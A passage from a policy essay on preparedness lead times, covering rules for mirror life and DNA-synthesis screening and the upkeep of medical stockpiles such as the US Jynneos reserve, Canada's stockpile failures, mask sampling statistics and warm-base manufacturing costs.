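| WHO influenza-sharing system | Indonesia's refusal, early 2007 | Adoption, May 2011 | 4 years |
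| EU law on gene-edited plants | Proposal, July 2023 | End of implementation, mid-2028 | 5 years |
| High seas treaty | Decision to negotiate, December 2017 | Entry into force, January 2026 | 8 years |
| US rule on DNA screening | Recommendation, December 2006 | Full force, October 2027 | 21 years |

Ten years from the warning is the end of 2034. If a new treaty took as long as the one on the high seas, work on it would have to begin now to finish by then, with no margin for delay.

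AI could leave too little time. If half of the remaining eight years is work that faster thinking can shorten, and AI soon makes that half ten times faster, the total falls to 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 years, which would bring the date forward to spring 2031. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the estimate of a decade assumed large investments that the warning has discouraged. But AI may also reduce the number of specialists the work requires. That could weaken an informal taboo, which works best while only a few laboratories could break it.

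This favours starting with the quicker measures. A research funder can refuse to pay for mirror cells by changing its grant conditions, which should take months, and a national agency can follow the American precedent of 1974 to 1976. Governments could also ask the few companies that sell mirror building blocks to check their customers, much as DNA sellers do. Treaty talks can go on in the meantime, and they would be easier if the main research countries already had similar rules.

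### Rules that come too early

Rules written for a technology that barely exists may cover the wrong things. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its genetic sequence, which arguably covered the harmless virus used as a smallpox vaccine. Epstein and colleagues recount that DNA companies feared that filling an ordinary order could be a serious crime, and the advisory board recommended repealing the law in 2006.

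Rules can also burden research that poses little danger. Some scientists think DNA screening is largely for show, since universities already oversee work with pathogens. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies may face less competition because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Free screening software reduces that problem, though small companies still need someone to investigate the matches.

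Rules can include dates for review. The American guidelines of 1976 are an encouraging example, because officials relaxed them within a few years as experiments showed that most genetic engineering was safer than they had feared. The new screening policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is a long time when AI is changing so fast. NTI wants the law to require one every two years. In October 2025, a team from Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI-redesigned proteins could get past some screening tools. The team also developed a software patch that caught 97% of the dangerous orders in a second test.

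A promise to review is not enough. The 2010 guidance came with a promise of regular reviews, but 13 years passed before it was revised. ARI, an advocacy group, recommends in *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that Congress write the updating process into law, so that agencies can change the technical details without a new bill. An expiry date would force a decision more reliably, but a good rule can then lapse by accident. American security rules for chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew them in time.

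The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is better designed. Its members review the science at least every four years, and they can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without asking every country to ratify again. Adding a new chemical does need ratification, so governments keep control over the treaty's scope.

A rule can also set limits that change when a specified event occurs. An agreement on mirror life could allow work on short mirror proteins now, but require a licence for all work towards a mirror ribosome once an independent panel finds that a laboratory has made a working part of one. It could also require the panel to propose looser limits if experiments with mirror molecules show that immune systems cope better than expected. Governments would have to appoint the panel and give it access to laboratories beforehand, because an argument about who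 should judge the evidence could use up the time gained by the early warning.

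## Keeping preparations ready for years

A finished defence can decay until it would again take a long time to put in place, while officials still count it as finished. Most laws stay in force until somebody repeals them, but stock expires, in a vaccine's case on a date known in advance. Companies without orders sell their machines, and finance ministries cut budgets for emergencies that haven't happened. If 15% of a trained team leaves each year and nobody replaces them, fewer than half remain after five years.

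The start-by rule also applies to every replacement. If a stock of vaccine expires at the end of 2029 and new doses take 18 months to arrive, the ministry has to order them by the middle of 2028, even if there is no sign of a threat at the time.

### The Jynneos reserve

Jynneos, a vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, protects against smallpox and its milder relative mpox. The United States bought it in case of a smallpox attack, and the national stockpile once held about 20 million doses, enough for 10 million people at two doses each. When mpox reached the country in May 2022, only about 2,400 doses were usable.

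The New York Times reported that August how this had happened. The frozen liquid vaccine lasted about three years, and officials did not promptly replace expired doses because they were putting money into a freeze-dried version that would last much longer. This was deferral, though they were waiting for a better vaccine rather than better AI. The freeze-dried version was a good idea, but US regulators did not approve it until 2025.

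The United States could not refill its stockpile quickly, even though the vaccine had already been designed and tested. The government still owned bulk vaccine in Denmark equivalent to about 16 million doses, but it had to be put into vials, and Bavarian Nordic had booked other customers. About a million finished doses were also waiting in Denmark, but the United States could not use most of them until its regulators had inspected the company's new filling plant. The regulators cleared nearly 800,000 doses on 27 July, 70 days after the first American case, by which time the country had more than 4,000 cases. In August they allowed clinics to inject a fifth of the usual dose into the skin, which stretched the supply up to fivefold. Most of the five million doses ordered in July were not due until 2023.

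An inspection in 2021 would have cost very little and saved many of those 70 days. No AI could have shortened the queue for the filling line.

ASPR, the US preparedness office, reports that the government is now buying the freeze-dried version, partly to replace doses used in the outbreak. It estimates that restocking Jynneos will cost $120 million a year from fiscal year 2027. For 13 products that the government developed or bought under an earlier programme, restocking costs rise from $126 million in 2025 to $947 million in 2029, more than the $750 million the president requested for the entire stockpile in 2026. Each successful new drug adds to the cost of staying prepared. ASPR warns that products with no other customers may disappear if the stockpile can't buy them.

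### Repeated warnings in Canada

Canada's public health stockpile has had similar trouble for at least 16 years. SooToday reports that internal audits found significant management problems in 2010 and 2013. Millions of the stockpile's N95 masks expired years before COVID-19 and nobody replaced them, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025). In 2021 the Auditor General concluded in *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices* that long-neglected problems had left the Public Health Agency less prepared than it could have been.

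The agency then hired more people. Nancy Hamzawi, one of its officials, told a House of Commons of Canada committee in February 2026 that the stockpile had about 100 employees, up from 34 before the pandemic. Still, more than $20 million of drugs spoiled in 2024 because somebody left a freezer door ajar.

The Auditor General examined that loss in *Public Health Emergency Stockpile* (2026), published in October. The agency took nine months to produce an action plan, and even then had not dealt with freezer capacity or the temperature monitoring system, according to The Canadian Press' *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026). According to a National Post report linked in Smith (2026), *Poor oversight and vague outlines*, the audit found a reserve overflowing with expired protective equipment from the pandemic. The government accepted the audit's recommendations, according to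 NetNewsLedger's *Auditor General Finds Costly Failures in Canadian Emergency Medical Stockpile* (2026).

Three weeks later, *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (Duggan and Morrison, 2026) reported a second loss, this time from a mechanical failure. The drug was a treatment for a biological threat. Alarms that phone someone when a freezer warms up are old technology, so solving this problem does not need to wait for better AI.

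Another audit, *Bird flu response working, but risks to public and animal health remain*, found a gap much like the one in the Jynneos reserve. By March 2025 Canada had secured 870,000 doses of bird flu vaccine for farmers, vets and others at risk. More than 95% were unused when they expired in February 2026. A stockpile can be worth having as insurance even if it goes unused, but the agency had not yet decided whether to buy more doses, although it already had financial approval.

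### Staggering and rotating stock

A government that buys its whole stock at once will usually see it all expire at once. If the stock lasts five years, the government can instead buy a fifth of it every year. Missing one year's purchase then leaves 80% of the stock in date, whereas missing the renewal of a bulk purchase leaves none. Yearly orders also help to keep the manufacturer's production line open.

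Rotation avoids much of the waste. New masks go into the reserve, and the oldest go out to hospitals that would have bought masks anyway. This works only if hospitals use enough of them. Let *S* be the stock, *L* its shelf life in years and *r* the remaining life that hospitals insist on. Each item can spend up to *L* − *r* years in the reserve, so hospitals must take at least

*S*/(*L* − *r*)

items a year. For a reserve of 900 million disposable masks that last five years, with one year left when hospitals receive them, that is 225 million a year. If hospitals use only 150 million, the other 75 million will expire before anyone wants them.

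The government can also pay a manufacturer or distributor to hold and rotate the reserve. Inspectors then have to count the stock without notice, because a supplier can earn more by selling the reserve during an ordinary shortage, in the hope of refilling it later.

Smallpox vaccine has too few everyday users for rotation to work at scale. For products like this, a longer shelf life saves more money than better logistics. If freeze-drying doubles the shelf life, the government needs to buy only half as many doses a year to keep the same number ready.

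### What a test of 40 masks can show

Manufacturers usually set a cautious expiry date that they are willing to guarantee. Masks may last longer in a cool, dry warehouse or fail sooner in a hot one, so testing them can prevent a government from throwing away good masks or relying on bad ones.

Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026) describes guidance published in November by NIOSH, the US agency that certifies respirators. Where no sampling expert is available, the stockpile's managers should:

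1. draw 40 masks at random from each production lot, from a mixture of pallets and boxes where practical
2. inspect every pallet, case, box and mask they handle for dust, light exposure, nearby chemicals or crushing
3. send the masks to an accredited laboratory, which measures how hard it is to breathe in and out through them
4. have the laboratory test the filters last, because that test uses salt; a mask passes if no more than 5% of particles get through

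If a fraction *p* of the lot is faulty, the chance that all 40 masks pass is (1 − *p*)^40. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7.2%. So if all 40 pass, the managers can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 7.2% of the lot is faulty. In a lot of a million masks, that still allows for up to about 72,000 faulty ones.

| Share of the lot that is faulty | Chance that 40 masks include at least one faulty one |
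|---|---|
| 1% | 33% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 99% |

The test can therefore detect widespread decay in a lot, but it is likely to miss a few bad masks. To be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the masks are bad, the laboratory would have to test 299 without a failure. The size of the lot hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, but it is very important to choose the masks at random. If heat has ruined one pallet in 50, a sample of 40 masks taken only from the pallet nearest the door will almost certainly miss the damage.

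A single failure is also hard to interpret. If one mask in a sample of 40 fails, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty masks in the lot rises to about 11%. But a lot with only 1% faulty masks would produce at least one failure in about a third of such samples. Managers should decide beforehand how to respond to a single failure, such as by testing another 100 masks before discarding the lot.

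These laboratory tests measure how well the filter works and how hard it is to breathe through the mask, but not how well the mask seals, so a batch with degraded straps could pass all three. A few people should also wear the masks in a fit test.

Recording the measurements is more useful than recording only whether the masks passed. Suppose the masks in one lot let through an average of 1.0% of particles one year, 1.8% the next and 2.6% the year after. Every mask still passes, but if the trend continues, the average will reach the 5% limit three years later. Seeing the trend early gives the ministry time to order replacements.

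Governments that test their stockpiles also need a budget to replace what fails. In 2018, tests showed that most of France's state reserve of more than 700 million masks was unusable, and officials ordered only about 100 million replacements. The country entered 2020 with little more than that. What's Up Doc's *Réserve sanitaire, prévention, dépistage* (2026) reports that on 30 November the French health ministry announced it would take direct control of the strategic stocks. This makes it clearer which minister is responsible, but it doesn't add any masks to the reserve.

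### Keeping production lines working

*Warm-base capacity* means production lines that a company keeps staffed and running at a low rate so that it can increase output quickly. Many of the American companies that started making masks in 2020 stopped when cheap imports returned. A closed line needs new workers, suppliers and perhaps certificates before it can reopen.

BARDA's *Sustainment of N95 Respirator Manufacturing Capacity* (2024) shows how a warm-base contract might work. BARDA offered to pay mask makers for 36 months to maintain a minimum level of production, set at no more than 10% of full capacity. Each company would then maintain its line without public money for five and a half years or until 30 September 2029, whichever came first. It could sell masks commercially but could not sell, close, mothball or dismantle any of the supported capacity without approval.

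Payments were due to begin in the summer of 2024 and end in 2027, and the company could close the line after September 2029. The promise would therefore keep the line open for only about two years after payments ended. Those two years are also riskier for the government than the paid period, since a ban on closing a factory is of little use if its owner goes bankrupt.

Steady orders would be a better guarantee that plants stay ready. ASPR (2026) acknowledged in November that manufacturers need continuing demand to keep experienced workers and maintain their production systems. It is looking at whether federal agencies could coordinate their purchases, and it expects the manufacturers it funds to be able to start using capacity when the government asks. Filling orders for real products also reveals faults that can go unnoticed while a plant is idle, as they did at the Baltimore vaccine factory.

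### When to hold stock and when to hold capacity

A stock is available on the first day of an emergency but eventually runs out. A factory can keep producing, but its output arrives late. To compare them, let *h* be the yearly cost of holding one month's supply, *K* the yearly cost of keeping enough production capacity, and *R* the number of months the factory needs to reach full output. A stock for an emergency of *M* months costs *M* × *h* a year. If capacity takes over after *R* months, the yearly cost is *K* + *R* × *h*. Capacity is therefore cheaper when

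*M* > *R* + *K*/*h*.

Suppose hospitals would need 300 million disposable masks a month. Each mask costs $1, lasts five years and costs five cents a year to store, so holding one costs 25 cents a year and *h* is $75 million. Public hospitals keep the factories working at 10% of capacity by buying 360 million masks a year, paying 40 cents more per mask than they would for imports, so *K* is $144 million. The factories need three months to reach full output, and this simple model omits what they produce before then.

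| Way to prepare for a 12-month emergency | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Stock for all 12 months | $900 million |
| Stock for three months, then production | $369 million |
| The same, with the stock rotated through hospitals | $189 million |

In this example, factory capacity is worth having if the emergency may last more than about five months. The last row is cheapest because hospitals already buy 360 million masks a year, well over the 225 million that rotation requires. With rotation, the government pays to store the reserve but doesn't have to replace expired masks. It still has to buy the first 900 million masks and, in an emergency, whatever the factories make.

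Reusable respirators are better stockpiled, because even at $50 each, 40 million for essential workers would cost only about $200 million a year, excluding storage and new filters. A vaccine against an unknown pathogen cannot be stockpiled yet, so the only option is to maintain the capacity to produce one.

Storing ingredients is a middle course. An executive order of August 2025, described in the American Hospital Association's *Administration orders six-month stockpile of ingredients for domestic drug supply*, directs ASPR to choose 26 critical drugs and stockpile six months' supply of their ingredients. Ingredients can be cheaper to store than finished drugs and may keep longer. But like the bulk Jynneos in Denmark, they still have to be made into finished products, so the order will help only if someone also reserves the machines that make the tablets and fill the vials.

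Britain is combining the two approaches. Hornbeck (2026), in *UK Health Security Agency to expand PPE stockpile*, describes a £1 billion health protection plan under which the government will maintain and replenish its stocks of protective equipment, in a range of products and sizes. The UK Health Security Agency will also set up testing and contact tracing systems that it can expand quickly in an emergency. The range of sizes matters because in 2020 many British nurses received masks that did not fit. The plan also includes a promise to replenish, which the Jynneos reserve lacked, but future governments will have to keep paying for it.

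### Long-term money and surprise exercises

Annual budgets work badly for stockpiles because a minister can save money this year by letting stock expire and leave a successor to face the shortage. In 2004 Congress instead set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases through Project BioShield, so companies could develop a drug knowing that the government had money to buy it. The ten years ended in 2013, around the time the early Jynneos doses were expiring, and Congress went back to setting the amount each year.

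A legislature that won't commit ten years of funding can still require the health ministry to publish how much of its stock is in date, when that stock expires and what replacing it will cost. The ministry can also sign multi-year contracts with a cancellation fee, so that cutting them saves less money. These contracts should let the ministry change products, or it may have to keep buying masks that have become obsolete.

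An unannounced test can show whether the stock would reach people in time, which records cannot. An inspector could, for example, order 20,000 masks for ten hospitals within 24 hours, and note when an official approves the order, when the lorries leave and when staff have masks that fit. Once a year, the government could pay a warm factory to run at full production for two days at short notice. In Canada, an inspector could warm the sensor in one freezer at night and time how long somebody takes to arrive.

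Unannounced exercises are a better test because managers who know the date can bring in their best staff and check the equipment the week before. Exercises disrupt ordinary work, so most should be small. The resulting recommendations also need deadlines and funding. Britain's Exercise Cygnus tested plans for an influenza pandemic in 2016 and produced 22 recommendations. Officials had completed only eight of them by June 2020.

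The arithmetic of the mask test also applies to hospitals. Even if 40 hospitals chosen at random all receive their masks on time, up to about 7% of the country's hospitals might not receive theirs on time.
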